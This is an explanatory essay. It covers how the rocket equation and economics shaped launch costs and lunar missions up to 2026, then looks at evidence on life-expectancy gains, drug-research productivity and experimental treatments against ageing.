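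A rocket speeds up by throwing exhaust out behind it, and it has to carry everything it will throw. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the equation that follows from this:

*V* = *u* × ln(*M* ÷ *m*)

Here *V* is the speed the rocket gains, *u* is the speed of its exhaust, *M* is its mass at ignition and *m* is its mass after the propellant is burned. Because of the logarithm, each equal increase in speed multiplies the required starting mass by the same factor.

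Take a 1,000-tonne rocket that burns kerosene and oxygen, with an exhaust speed of about 3.4 kilometres a second. Reaching low Earth orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres a second, including what the rocket loses to gravity and air resistance on the way up. The ratio of *M* to *m* must then be

exp(9.4 ÷ 3.4) ≈ 15.9,

so 937 tonnes of the rocket must be propellant and only 63 tonnes can arrive. If the tanks and engines weigh 6% as much as the propellant, they take up 56 of those 63 tonnes and leave about 7 for cargo. If they weigh 7%, the rocket cannot reach orbit even when empty.

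Designers get around this by dropping empty stages during the flight. Suppose the same rocket has two stages, each supplying half the speed. The first burn leaves 251 tonnes, including a 45-tonne empty stage, which the rocket drops. The second burn reduces the remaining 206 tonnes to 52, of which about 42 are cargo, six times as much as before.

A new fuel could not improve these numbers much, because exhaust speed depends on the energy that the chemical reaction releases. Hydrogen and oxygen give about 4.5 kilometres a second, close to the best any practical combination can achieve, and Apollo's Saturn V already burned them in its upper stages. The exhaust speed of chemical rockets had therefore reached the flat end of its S-curve before the first Moon landing.

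The price of a launch has much more room to fall. The two-stage rocket burns 21 kilograms of propellant for each kilogram of cargo. If propellant costs 50 cents a kilogram, that comes to about $11, whereas launches cost thousands of dollars per kilogram of cargo. Most of the difference pays for hardware that flies once and for the people who build and launch it, and no physical limit keeps either cost near its present level.

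### Distance, landings, mass and price

Human spaceflight made no progress in distance from 1970 to 2026. The crew of Apollo 13 set the record in April 1970, about 400,000 kilometres from Earth, as they swung behind the Moon on the way home from their failed mission. Four astronauts on Artemis II broke it in April 2026, according to NASA, but only by a small margin because they also flew round the Moon.

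Nobody has landed on the Moon for 54 years. Twenty-four Apollo astronauts flew there between 1968 and 1972, and 12 of them landed, according to Republic World's *NASA Overhauls Artemis Moon Program, Targets 2028 Lunar Landing* (2026). Artemis II took four more people there without landing, bringing the total who have made the trip to 28.

The mass launched into orbit grew by 4% a year between 2000 and 2019 and has grown by 31% a year since 2020, reaching about 4,900 tonnes in 2025, according to the University of Cambridge's *Space cargo costs could fall more than 90% by 2040*. At 31% a year, a quantity nearly quadruples in five years.

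Price per kilogram is the most commonly cited measure and the hardest to determine. Many contracts are private or secret, and CSIS's *Space Launch to Low Earth Orbit* cautions that the definition of launch cost is itself open to interpretation. The longest consistent series comes from Terzi and Nicoli's *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026), which estimates the cost of building and flying each rocket and divides it by the rocket's maximum payload.

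| Yardstick | Around 1970 | The long pause | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farthest crew from Earth | About 400,000 km (1970) | A few hundred km | Slightly beyond the 1970 record (2026) |
| People who have walked on the Moon | 12 by the end of 1972 | 12 | 12 |
| Growth in mass launched, % a year | – | 4 (2000–2019) | 31 (since 2020) |
| World average cost per kg, 2024 dollars | About 20,000 | About the same until the early 1990s | 3,868 (2025) |

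### Apollo and the Shuttle

Launch costs fell faster in the first decade of spaceflight than they have since. America's first satellite launcher, Vanguard, cost about $895,000 per kilogram in 2018 dollars, about 170 times as much as the Saturn V a decade later. These estimates come from *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost* (Jones, 2018), a review by a NASA systems engineer.

| Launcher | Largest load to low orbit, tonnes | Cost per launch, $ million | Cost per kg, $ |
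|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn V | 140 | 728 | 5,200 |
| Space Shuttle | 27.5 | 1,697 | 61,700 |
| Falcon 9 | 22.8 | 62 | 2,720 |
| Falcon Heavy | 63.8 | 90 | 1,410 |

The Saturn V was cheap per kilogram because it was enormous, but few customers had 140 tonnes to launch into low orbit. Its main job was the harder one of sending about 45 tonnes to the Moon, and each landing mission brought back three astronauts and some rocks.

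NASA designed the Space Shuttle to be cheaper by returning most of the vehicle to Earth for reuse. In the early 1970s, experts expected launches to cost $400–600 per kilogram by the 1980s, according to the *Feasibility Study For Multiply Reusable Space Launch System* (2021). The Shuttle instead cost about 12 times as much per kilogram as the Saturn V. Workers had to refurbish it extensively between flights. Launch operations needed about 10,000 contractors and 1,000 civil servants. Together with running missions and looking after astronauts, launch operations accounted for a third of operating costs. About another quarter went on supporting NASA's centres and the programme in general.

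Most of those people drew a salary whether or not a Shuttle flew. If a programme costs $3 billion a year however often it flies, four flights a year cost $750 million each and forty would cost $75 million each. NASA had planned to spread the cost over many flights by putting every American payload on the Shuttle, including commercial and military ones. After the *Challenger* accident in 1986, it kept the Shuttle mostly for work that needed astronauts, so the flight rate stayed low and the cost of each flight stayed high.

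Cost per kilogram is a slightly unfair measure for the Shuttle, which also carried a crew and served as a workshop in orbit. For a fairer test, Jones compares deliveries to the International Space Station. The Shuttle could bring 16 tonnes at about $106,000 per kilogram. A Falcon 9 could bring only 6 tonnes, because it needs a separate capsule for the cargo, at about $25,000 per kilogram. That is a fourfold improvement, compared with 23-fold for plain cargo to low orbit.

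### Why Falcon 9 was cheaper

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, introduced the Falcon 9 in 2010. The rocket's price was already low before the company began landing and reusing boosters, though most people associate the two. SpaceX first landed a booster in December 2015, and when Jones wrote in 2018, it had reused only a few and the savings from reuse were still to come.

The early savings came from organisation and simple design. SpaceX made most parts itself, in one large factory, and estimated that subcontractors would have charged three to five times as much for the same work. The Falcon 9 used only one type of engine, whereas other rockets used two or three to gain performance. Its engines burned kerosene and oxygen, as the Saturn V's first stage had. NASA's cost model predicted that developing the rocket under a traditional contract would cost $1,383 million, while SpaceX's estimated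 cost was $443 million. These savings required no new physics, which suggests that launches could have become cheaper much earlier.

Reuse then made it possible to fly far more often. SpaceX's president said in 2017 that refurbishing one early booster had cost "substantially less than half" the price of a new one. In 2025 Falcon 9 made 165 launches, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Starship Catch Brings First Upper-Stage Recovery*. Until Falcon 9 expanded the market, the world made only 25 to 35 commercial launches a year.

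### The experience curve since 1960

Terzi and Nicoli's July 2026 study in *PNAS Nexus* covers 4,405 launches by more than 330 rocket configurations. They estimate that the average cost of launching a kilogram to low Earth orbit fell more than 20-fold, from $87,023 in 1960 to $3,868 in 2025.

They tested the costs against Wright's law, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936. It holds that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output doubles, and that percentage is the learning rate. For launches, output is the total payload capacity that rockets have sent up since 1960:

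cost per kilogram = constant × (cumulative payload)⁻ᵇ.

The data gave *b* = 0.34, so each doubling of cumulative payload multiplies launch cost by 2^−0.34, or about 0.79. This is a learning rate of 21.2%. Solar panels, the usual example of a technology that gets cheaper with experience, had a learning rate of 20.2% between 1975 and 2019, and nineteenth-century steamship freight had one of 15.5%. But solar panels went through many more doublings, so between 1975 and 2023 their price fell by 99.8%, while launch costs fell by 85.3%.

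The cost of spaceflight fell unevenly. Terzi and Nicoli calculate a learning rate of 17% during the Cold War and 44% afterwards, and a statistical test put the change in slope at 2010, the year Falcon 9 first flew.

They also separated two ways for the average to fall. Individual rockets can become cheaper as their makers gain experience, or customers can switch to rockets that were cheaper to begin with. Before 1995 the whole decline came from switching, while costs within each family of rockets rose. Since 1995 both have contributed, but switching has contributed more. Within a family, each doubling of payload has cut costs by only about 6%, or 8% since the Cold War. The steep curve for launches as a whole therefore mostly reflects new rockets replacing old ones, much as in Thiel's history of travel. Such replacements depend on someone deciding to build a better rocket, and few people succeeded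 in building one between Apollo and Falcon 9.

The 2025 estimate of cost per kilogram is probably too low. At 22.8 tonnes each, 165 Falcon 9 flights could carry about 3,760 tonnes, or 77% of that year's world total of 4,900 tonnes. Terzi and Nicoli attribute about 75% of the total to SpaceX, so they seem to credit each flight with close to its maximum load. A booster that saves fuel for landing cannot lift that much, and many satellite payloads fill the rocket's cargo space before they reach its weight limit. If flights average 17 tonnes, the cost per kilogram is a third higher but has still fallen about 17-fold since 1960.

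### What the forecast for 2040 assumes

Terzi and Nicoli's central forecast is that the average cost will fall to $1,569 per kilogram in 2030 and $273 in 2040. At the 21.2% learning rate they report for the whole period, getting from $3,868 to $273 would take

ln(273 ÷ 3,868) ÷ ln(0.788) ≈ 11.1 doublings

of cumulative payload, an increase of more than 2,000-fold. Their central scenario has payload growing at 13.3% a year, the average for 2010–2025. That rate multiplies cumulative payload by about 6.5 in 15 years, which is only 2.7 doublings. At 13.3% a year, 11 doublings would take until the late 2080s.

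The forecast reaches $273 because it uses the steeper slope since 2010. The published costs and growth rate imply that this slope is a fall of about 63% per doubling. The table shows how much the forecast changes with the choice of slope.

| Learning rate | Basis | Doublings needed to reach $273 | Cost in 2040 after 2.7 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Within rocket families, since the Cold War | 32 | $3,090 |
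| 21.2% | All launches, 1960–2025 | 11 | $2,030 |
| 44% | All launches, since the Cold War | 4.6 | $810 |
| about 63% | All launches, since 2010 | 2.7 | $273 |

Two findings support using recent data. The change in 2010 is statistically clear, and when Terzi and Nicoli fitted their model to data up to 2015 and compared its predictions with later costs, they concluded that the method tends to underestimate cost reductions. But payload growth of 13.3% a year from 2010 to 2025 amounts to only about 2.7 doublings, and in that period one cheap rocket took over most of the world's launches. A rocket can do that only once, and SpaceX already has about 75% of the total, so another cost reduction of the same size needs another new vehicle.

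The forecast therefore depends largely on Starship, the much larger rocket that SpaceX is testing. Terzi and Nicoli cite estimates of about $1,000 per kilogram once it enters service and below $500 within a few years. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), a proposal for putting machine-learning computers into orbit, also combines a learning curve with Starship's planned specifications. In its analysis, customer prices of $200 per kilogram or less are plausible by the mid-2030s, but launches are unlikely to grow fast enough for this unless companies other than SpaceX build large satellite networks of their own.

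Another difficulty is that the launch business could shrink even as tonnage grows. In 2025, launching 4,900 tonnes at $3,868 per kilogram cost about $19 billion. Terzi expects tonnage to rise more than sixfold by 2040, to around 32,000 tonnes a year, which would cost less than $9 billion at $273 per kilogram. Launch companies would then have to finance a generation of new rockets from a smaller business, or charge far more than their costs.

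### Who keeps the savings

Not every buyer has seen prices fall. Moon Kim, a NASA analyst, used the agency's internal accounts to study 88 uncrewed missions launched between 1996 and 2024. After inflation, the cost per kilogram rose by 2.82% a year, enough to more than double it in 28 years, according to Space Insider's *Study Finds NASA Launch Costs Are Rising, Defying Market Assumptions* (2025). Kim found no significant change after a new provider entered in 2016. NASA's own bureaucracy does not explain the increase, because the portion paid directly to launch companies rose faster, by 4% a year.

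NASA paid an average of $152,000 per kilogram, about 40 times Terzi and Nicoli's world average for 2025, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Kim divided what NASA paid by each spacecraft's weight, not by the rocket's capacity, and science probes are often light and travel far. NASA also pays for extra safety checks and custom work. The rise in NASA's cost per kilogram is therefore more informative than its level. Routine cargo flights to the space station, however, which use standard capsules, became 1.9% cheaper each year between 2012 and 2022.

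An earlier abstract by Kim (2024), in *Counting Stars and Costs*, helps to reconcile these results with the Falcon 9's low price. It distinguishes between two effects. Handing launches to private firms brought a one-off saving, which earlier comparisons with the Shuttle had confirmed, while competition should bring a continuing fall in prices. Kim's data cast doubt only on the continuing fall. Four American companies provided nearly all the country's launches in 2024, and NASA cannot easily wait for a better price when a planet will be in the right position for only a few weeks.

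SpaceX's price list is further evidence of this. Rao (2026), in *Prices and Competition in Vertically Integrated Launch Markets*, calculates that SpaceX's flight experience should have cut the real cost of a Falcon 9 launch by about 70% between 2012 and 2026. The advertised price fell by less than 6%. The 70% figure assumes a 15% learning rate, NASA's default for such estimates, and outsiders cannot check it against SpaceX's accounts. With the 6–8% learning rate that Terzi and Nicoli find within rocket families, the same experience would still cut costs by around 40%.

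Rao's explanation is that SpaceX is its own best customer. About three-fifths of Falcon 9 flights carry satellites for Starlink, its internet service. Suppose a launch costs SpaceX $30 million and a rocket full of Starlink satellites earns $60 million before that cost. As long as rockets are scarce, SpaceX gives up $60 million in Starlink earnings whenever it sells a launch to someone else, so it will not charge less than that. If better engineering cuts the cost to $15 million, the minimum price is still $60 million, and SpaceX keeps the $15 million saved on each flight. In Rao's model, rival launch companies can then raise their prices too, because SpaceX leaves them more customers.

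The argument depends on launch capacity staying scarce. If Starship can fly more often than Starlink needs, SpaceX has a reason to sell the spare flights cheaply. High prices also attract new launch companies, though Rao finds that the same conditions discourage new satellite networks. Concentration also has an advantage, because a single supplier gains experience faster. Rao cites *Competition, Procurement and Learning-By-Doing in the Space Launch Industry* (Su, Yang and Sweeting, 2026), which found that mergers like the one that created United Launch Alliance, the main American supplier before SpaceX, may even benefit the government as a buyer.

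The cost of a launch to the provider is a better measure of technological progress than the price charged to customers, and it has clearly fallen. The price, which limits what customers can afford to do in space, has fallen much less since Falcon 9 arrived.

### Starship in 2026

SpaceX wants to recover both parts of Starship, the booster that lifts it off the ground and the upper stage that continues to orbit. A Falcon 9 upper stage flies only once, and it is the largest part of that rocket still thrown away. Reusing both stages of Starship would avoid that loss but reduce the cargo it can carry, because both stages must save propellant for landing and the upper stage needs a heat shield.

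Starship's upper stage first reached orbit in September 2026, on the rocket's 14th test flight. Lapointe's *Starship Flight 15 Lifts Off, SpaceX Fails to Catch Booster* reported that it was meant to circle the Earth about six times, but SpaceX brought it down early because of an engine problem. The next flight lifted off on 13 November. After 14 orbits and about 22.5 hours, the upper stage returned to Texas on 14 November, where the launch tower caught it between two mechanical arms for the first time.

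The Flight 15 booster did not return to the launch tower. SpaceX first blamed a guidance problem, according to *SpaceX says Starship Flight 15 booster aborted 'chopsticks' landing catch after launch*. IBTimes UK later reported that a low-fuel alarm had ended the burn meant to return the booster to the tower, leaving it out of position. The booster diverted to the Gulf of Mexico, and its safety system destroyed it. The tower had caught boosters on three earlier flights, so SpaceX has now recovered both parts of the rocket, but never from the same flight.

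The Shuttle's history shows that recovering a spacecraft does not by itself make launches cheap. Shuttles landed more than a hundred times, but the work of preparing them to fly again made them the most expensive large launcher in Jones's list. Starship's costs will depend on how much work its heat shield and engines need between flights, which a single catch cannot show.

### The date of the next Moon landing

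NASA plans to land astronauts on the Moon in 2028, on Artemis IV. In 2019 the goal was 2024, according to Futurism's *NASA Cancels Moon Landing Mission*. The landing was planned for Artemis III until February 2026, but NASA's independent safety panel objected that the mission would attempt too many things for the first time. Artemis III will now stay in Earth orbit, where its crew will practise docking in 2027 with test versions of two landers, a Starship and one from Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company.

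The rocket equation explains much of the remaining difficulty. A Starship uses almost all its propellant to reach low orbit. To go on to the Moon, it has to refill its tanks in orbit from a depot stocked by tanker flights. Nobody has yet transferred such large amounts of extremely cold propellant between spacecraft. SpaceX expects to demonstrate this for the first time in early 2027 and to land an uncrewed Starship on the Moon late that year, according to The Vanguard USA's *NASA*. Blue Origin has redesigned its first crewed landing to avoid refuelling, using three extra stages that work like those of an ordinary rocket.

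CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* reported in October that NASA will delay choosing between the two landers for as long as it can, so that trouble at one company doesn't have to delay the landing. The safety panel is still worried that each company has to complete only one uncrewed landing before carrying people. Both landers are unfinished and the first refuelling test is still to come, so the 2028 schedule leaves almost no room for failure. China aims to land its own astronauts by 2030.

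### Physics, politics and demand

Physics makes a trip to the Moon expensive, but it doesn't explain why the trips stopped. The rocket equation was the same in 1969 as in 1973, and Apollo's engineers had already worked within it to land six crews. A physical limit would also have kept launch prices high in general, but they later fell a long way with the same kind of engine.

Politics explains the end of the landings much better. The United States went to the Moon to beat the Soviet Union. The Space Task Group recorded budget cuts that were already deep two months after the first landing, so Apollo lost its funding while its results were still improving. Artemis fits the same explanation because it has a new rival and a new deadline, but slow progress on its rockets and landers shows that political will is not enough.

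Weak incentives and low demand seem to explain the long pause in launch prices better than budgets do. Governments bought most launches and cared more about reliability and national prestige than about cost. Jones adds that spreading the work across many contractors and states was politically necessary and made rockets expensive. There were few customers besides governments. Bringing anything back from orbit costs so much that the only profitable payloads have been satellites that send signals home, according to The New Atlantis' *Walmart, But for Space*. The article describes a vicious circle in which expensive rockets lead to expensive payloads, which keep launches rare and rockets expensive.

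SpaceX broke the circle in two steps. First, NASA signed a $1.6 billion contract in 2008 for 12 cargo flights to the space station, which gave the company a steady customer before Falcon 9 had flown. Gaetani and Whalley (2026) suggest in *Old Space, New Space* that creating such markets may be the most important thing governments do for space technology. The second step was Starlink, which made SpaceX its own largest customer, so it no longer had to wait for others to buy launches.

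It is harder to say how much the end of the Cold War contributed. Terzi and Nicoli credit the faster fall in costs after 1989 to international cooperation and private firms. But their post-Cold War period includes Falcon 9, which would make the fall look faster whatever had happened in the 1990s. Costs did start falling again in the early 1990s, well before SpaceX existed. Former Soviet rockets were among the cheapest of that decade, though subsidies may have held their prices down.

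High costs and low demand still reinforce each other in human flight beyond Earth orbit, because no private business yet makes money from sending people to the Moon. Beyond the Moon, physics becomes a greater constraint. A crew using chemical engines needs about six months or more to reach Mars. A much quicker journey would need a vastly larger ship, because doubling the speed a rocket must gain squares the ratio of its fuelled mass to its empty mass. Cheap launches can ease the problem, though not remove it, by making it affordable to send extra propellant and heavier supplies. With more supplies, crews would depend less on the recycling equipment that long missions have seemed to require.

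## Life expectancy and research on ageing

Medicine has no agreed equation for its main physical limit, as rocketry does, so arguments about how much longer people could live rest mostly on records of deaths. Life expectancy in most rich countries has kept rising, but more slowly than it did for most of the twentieth century. Whether that means medical progress is slowing depends on what kind of longer life is meant.

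### Average life, longest life and the speed of ageing

Demographers usually calculate life expectancy as the average number of years people would live if one year's death rates at every age never changed. Preventing a child's death adds about eighty years to one life, so falling child mortality can raise life expectancy a great deal even if nobody ages more slowly.

Maximum lifespan is the greatest verified age anyone has reached. Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who died in 1997 aged 122, still holds the record. Vaupel, Villavicencio and Bergeron-Boucher (2020), in *Demographic Perspectives on the Rise of Longevity*, don't take how long her record has stood as a sign of a limit, since an earlier record lasted 52 years. They find that the age of the world's oldest person has risen over the long run by about a month and a half per year, half as fast as the highest national life expectancy.

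Demographers measure the speed of ageing by how steeply the risk of death rises with age. The British actuary Benjamin Gompertz discovered in 1825 that this risk rises exponentially. Adult death rates double about every eight years, according to *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors*.

### Why halving every death rate adds only eight years

Gompertz's rule is

death rate at age *x* = *a* × exp(*b* × *x*),

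where *a* sets the general level of risk and *b* sets how fast it climbs. *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* fits the rule to American men in 2010–2019 and finds that it works well from age 40, with *b* at 0.085 a year. The doubling time is then 0.693 ÷ 0.085, or 8.2 years.

If medicine halved the death rate at every age, a man of 70 would face the risk that a man of 62 faces now. The same shift would apply at other ages, so deaths would come about eight years later. Halving the rates again would add only another eight years. A treatment that slowed the rise in death rates with age would add far more. The table applies the fitted rule to men who reach 40.

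| Change in death rates after age 40 | Average age at death |
|---|---|
| None | 80 |
| Halved at every age | 88 |
| Cut by 90% at every age | 106 |
| Climb half as fast, doubling every 16 years | 105 |
| Stay at the age-40 level for life | 615 |

The larger figures are only illustrations, because they extend the rule far beyond the ages with good data. In a similar calculation for Switzerland, *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan* finds that half of people would live past the age of 1,992 if they kept the death risk of a 20-year-old for ever.

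So far, medicine has lowered death rates without slowing their rise with age. Vaupel and colleagues found that a 70-year-old Frenchwoman in 2016 had the same risk of death as a 59-year-old in 1966, a gain of eleven years. At 90 the gain was only six years, so the risk now rises more steeply in late life than it used to. Gavrilova and Gavrilov (2025), in *The Compensation Effect of Mortality*, find a related pattern across countries. Death rates rise faster with age in populations where they are low in early adulthood. In industrialised countries, the rates converge at an age of 95 to 100, about where they converged three decades ago.

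### The straight line from 1840

The best-known evidence against a slowdown is in Oeppen and Vaupel's *Broken limits to life expectancy* (2002), which tracks the highest national life expectancy for women in each year since 1840. This record rose from a little over 45 years in Sweden to almost 85 in Japan. The rise was almost perfectly linear, at 0.243 years, or almost three months, per year. Oeppen and Vaupel calculated that the record would reach 100 in about six decades if the trend continued.

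They also listed the ceilings that experts had proposed. In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin put the highest possible life expectancy at 64.75 years, unaware that women in New Zealand had already passed it. In 1990 the demographer S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues wrote that people aged 50 should not expect more than another 35 years without major breakthroughs against ageing. Japanese women passed that mark in 1996. On average, the ceilings that were passed were exceeded five years after publication.

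Life expectancy can rise at a steady rate even as the causes of the rise change. Before 1950 most of the gain came from fewer deaths among the young, and later most of it came from fewer deaths among people over 65. *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?*, a reassessment from the French demographic institute Ined, disputes that the rise was steady. It finds that life expectancy rose more slowly while medicine was reducing heart disease than during the earlier fight against infections.

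Record life expectancy has also fallen behind the trend since 2002. Japanese women's life expectancy rose from almost 85 around 2000 to just over 87 in 2016, a gain of about two years rather than the nearly four expected from the trend. Vaupel and colleagues, who reported the 2016 figure, nevertheless wrote that the historical pace had continued.

### Slower gains since 1990

Olshansky returned to the question in 2024 in *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*. He and his colleagues examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries where people live longest, plus Hong Kong and the United States. They defined radical life extension as a gain in life expectancy of three years per decade. Gains had slowed almost everywhere, with Hong Kong and South Korea as exceptions, according to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its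 Upper Limit*.

Olshansky's threshold of 0.3 years gained per year is higher than the 0.243 in Oeppen and Vaupel's trend for record life expectancy, so a country could match that trend and still miss the threshold. The fall in the rate of gain is therefore better evidence of a slowdown than the failure to reach 0.3.

Olshansky's team also calculated a newborn's chance of reaching 100, which averaged 5.1% for girls and 1.8% for boys in *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* The chances were highest in Hong Kong, at 12.8% and 4.4%. Vaupel and colleagues had forecast that most children born since 2000 in the longest-lived countries would reach 100. The results differ so much mainly because Vaupel's team assumed that life expectancy would keep rising by two years a decade, while Olshansky's team seems to have applied 2019 death rates to a whole lifetime.

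Olshansky's team calculated that raising men's life expectancy from 82 to 83 would take a 9.5% cut in death rates, close to the 8% that Gompertz's rule implies. They calculated that raising women's from 88 to 89 would take a 20.3% cut, which is much more than the rule implies.

Biologists who replied to the paper mostly accepted its data but objected to its title. Steven Austad, of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, called it a compelling account of the recent past. Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research on reversing ageing, agreed that large gains would need fundamental breakthroughs but said the paper gave no reason to call them implausible. The paper says its limits are not "brick walls". Austad and Olshansky have had a bet since 2000 on whether the first person to reach 150 is already alive, and Austad says the paper does not change the bet. Both men agree that nobody will reach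 that age unless someone first finds a way to slow ageing.

### Birth cohorts and leading regions

Life expectancy calculated from a single year's death rates can mislead, because nobody lives a whole life under those rates. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) instead follows people by year of birth in 23 rich countries. In the leading countries, people born in each year from 1900 to 1938 lived on average 0.46 years longer than those born the year before. At that pace, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average.

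Most people born from 1939 onwards are still alive, so Andrade and colleagues used six methods to forecast how long the survivors would live. In the leading countries, the forecast gain in life expectancy fell to between 0.22 and 0.29 years per birth year, a slowdown of 37% to 52%. No group born up to 2000 was forecast to live to 100 on average.

Forecasts of this kind have underestimated life expectancy before. When the team used the methods to predict life expectancy for people born in 1919–1938, one method's predictions were too low by 2.4 years on average. That error is 79% of the gap the method now predicts between the old trend and future life expectancy. The most accurate method was off by only 0.36 years, or 13% of its predicted gap, and it still forecast a 37% slowdown.

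More than half of the slowdown comes from smaller gains among children under five, whose deaths are already recorded rather than forecast. In Switzerland, falling mortality under age five added 0.24 years of life expectancy per birth year in the earlier period but only 0.07 in the later one. The contribution from people over 60 barely changed, from 0.11 to a forecast 0.09. So few children now die that there is little room for further gains at that age, while progress against death in old age looks about as fast as before. Even if death rates fell twice as fast as forecast, the Swiss gain would be 0.32 years per birth year, against 0.52 in the earlier period.

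*Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) found a more hopeful pattern in 450 regions of western Europe. The table shows how many days life expectancy rose per year in the tenth of regions where it was highest and the tenth where it was lowest.

| Regions | 1992–1999 | 2000–2009 | 2010–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest-lived, men | 90 | 97 | 77 |
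| Longest-lived, women | 60 | 66 | 44 |
| Shortest-lived, men | 129 | 106 | 59 |
| Shortest-lived, women | 94 | 75 | 39 |

Most of the slowdown happened in the regions that were already behind. Bonnet and colleagues link it to deaths between ages 55 and 74, which became more common in parts of Germany and France. Those deaths can hardly reflect a biological limit, since people elsewhere in Europe avoid them. In the leading regions, women gained 44 days of life expectancy a year, half the pace of the 1840–2000 record, so the paper's description of the gains there as "remarkably stable" is generous.

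### Eroom's law

Research on new drugs shows a much clearer decline. In 2012 the analyst Jack Scannell and three colleagues reported that the number of new drugs American regulators approved per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, after Moore's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards. By 2010 the same money produced roughly one eightieth as many drugs as in 1950. Bloom and colleagues found a similar pattern for cancer trials.

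Scannell's team proposed four main causes. New drugs have to compete with effective older ones, which become cheap when their patents expire. The team called this the "better than the Beatles" problem, since few people would buy new songs if the old ones were free and nobody tired of them. Regulators demand more evidence after each safety scandal and rarely relax their requirements later. Companies had grown used to adding staff and money without much return. Finally, the industry had come to rely on testing huge numbers of chemicals against single molecules in the laboratory, which may predict the chemicals' effects on patients less well than older methods did.

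Only the last of these concerns the difficulty of discovery, and the first results from past success. The measure also counts a cure for a deadly infection the same as a tenth blood pressure pill, so it has the same weakness as Huebner's list of inventions.

The decline stopped after 2010, at least for a time. A 2020 analysis co-written by Scannell found that approvals per dollar had started rising again, though they remained far below the level of the 1950s. The analysis attributed this to better evidence for choosing targets, including genetic studies, a shift towards rare diseases, and more flexible regulators. The last two can raise the number of approvals without making research better.

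A drug against ageing would have no effective older drug to outperform, but it would need unusually strong evidence because healthy people would take it for years.

### What works in mice

Scientists have already slowed ageing in mice in several ways. Researchers have known since 1935 that rodents live longer when they eat about 30% less. A 1996 study showed that a mutation in a single gene lengthens mouse life by more than 40%; the mutation also stunts the pituitary gland. *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* (Austad, Kaeberlein and Miller, 2026) reviews these results and a large American programme that tests drugs.

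The programme repeats each experiment at three sites, uses genetically varied mice and publishes its failures. Fourteen drugs or combinations have lengthened the mice's lives. Rapamycin, which doctors give to transplant patients, has the largest effect of any single drug, raising median lifespan by 23% in males and 26% in females. Adding the diabetes drug acarbose raised the figure for males to 29%. Treatment that starts in middle age can give nearly the full benefit, which surprised researchers who thought of ageing as damage that builds up throughout life.

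About 80% of these mice die of cancer, so a drug could lengthen their lives just by preventing tumours. Rapamycin seems to do more. When pathologists examined treated mice at 22 months, nine of ten age-related changes in their organs were less common, five of them significantly so.

Other findings are less encouraging for people. Nine of the fourteen treatments worked only in males, and nobody knows why. Experts chose the substances the programme tests, but only about 15% work at the first dose tried. Several substances that had lengthened life in other laboratories, including the diabetes drug metformin, failed to do so in the programme's tests. Restricting food lengthened the lives of rhesus monkeys in one long study but not in another. Austad and colleagues state that no drug is known to slow ageing in humans.

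### The first trial of cell reprogramming

In 2006 the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka showed that four genes can turn an adult cell back into something like a stem cell. Partial reprogramming uses some of these genes briefly, so that an old cell regains features of a young one but remains the same type of cell, such as a nerve or skin cell. In 2020 David Sinclair's laboratory at Harvard and its collaborators used three of the genes to regrow damaged optic nerves and reverse vision loss in mice.

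The first human trial began in 2026. Life Biosciences, which Sinclair co-founded, announced on 9 June that it had treated its first patient (Ledford, 2026, *World-first*). A virus carries the three genes into nerve cells in the eye, where the genes are active only while the patient takes an antibiotic. The company plans to treat up to 12 people with glaucoma and later some with another disease of the optic nerve.

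The trial mainly tests safety, because reprogramming could push some cells towards cancer. The eye is a sensible place to start, since side effects there are less likely to be fatal. Doctors will also check whether patients' vision improves, according to NDTV's *Sci-Fi Becomes Reality*. In a 29 November newsletter post, *Dr. Sinclair, ER-100, SL-100, and Longevity for Bean*, Griffin (2026) still describes the theory as unproven in people.

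If patients see better, the trial will have shown that the method can repair a nerve, but not that patients age more slowly or will live longer. The company's chief scientist told Ledford that the company is treating one disease at a time and is not yet trying to rejuvenate the whole body.

### What a trial would have to measure

The obvious test of a drug against ageing is whether people who take it live longer, but Gompertz's rule implies that the answer would emerge slowly. Suppose a drug taken from age 70 slowed the yearly rise in death risk by a tenth. The treated group's death rate would be only about 4% lower than the untreated group's after five years, and about 12% lower after fifteen. A trial would need a very large number of volunteers to distinguish such a small difference from chance.

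Trials can get results sooner by counting diseases instead of deaths. Scientists have spent nearly a decade trying to start a trial called TAME, which would give metformin to older people and record how long they stay free of several common illnesses of old age. American regulators accepted this measure. The trial would cost about $50 million, and nobody has paid for it, perhaps because metformin is off patent and costs little more than aspirin. Metformin's failure in mice has also weakened the case for using it, and Austad and colleagues suggest that scientists choosing today might pick a different drug.

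A reliable blood test would save even more time. Many laboratories already estimate "biological age" from chemical marks on DNA and other traits that change with age. Austad and colleagues compare such tests to a car's odometer, which has to be read twice, some time apart, to give a speed. They want a test that works like a speedometer, and propose 12 traits that differ between slow-ageing and normal mice in a single measurement. Most of the evidence comes from one laboratory, only two of the traits can be measured in blood plasma so far, and nobody has shown that the traits predict how long an individual mouse or person will live.

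Trials in dogs may provide an answer sooner, because dogs age faster than people but share their homes and many of their diseases. A trial of rapamycin in pet dogs is under way, and it includes enough animals to give it an 80% chance of detecting a 9% change in lifespan.

### Longevity escape velocity

De Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, argued that people alive today might live indefinitely even without a complete cure for ageing. If the first treatments gave people 30% more healthy life, scientists would have about twenty extra years to develop better treatments for them, and those treatments would keep them alive long enough to benefit from further improvements. People would reach escape velocity when death rates fell so quickly that a person's remaining life expectancy no longer shrank with age.

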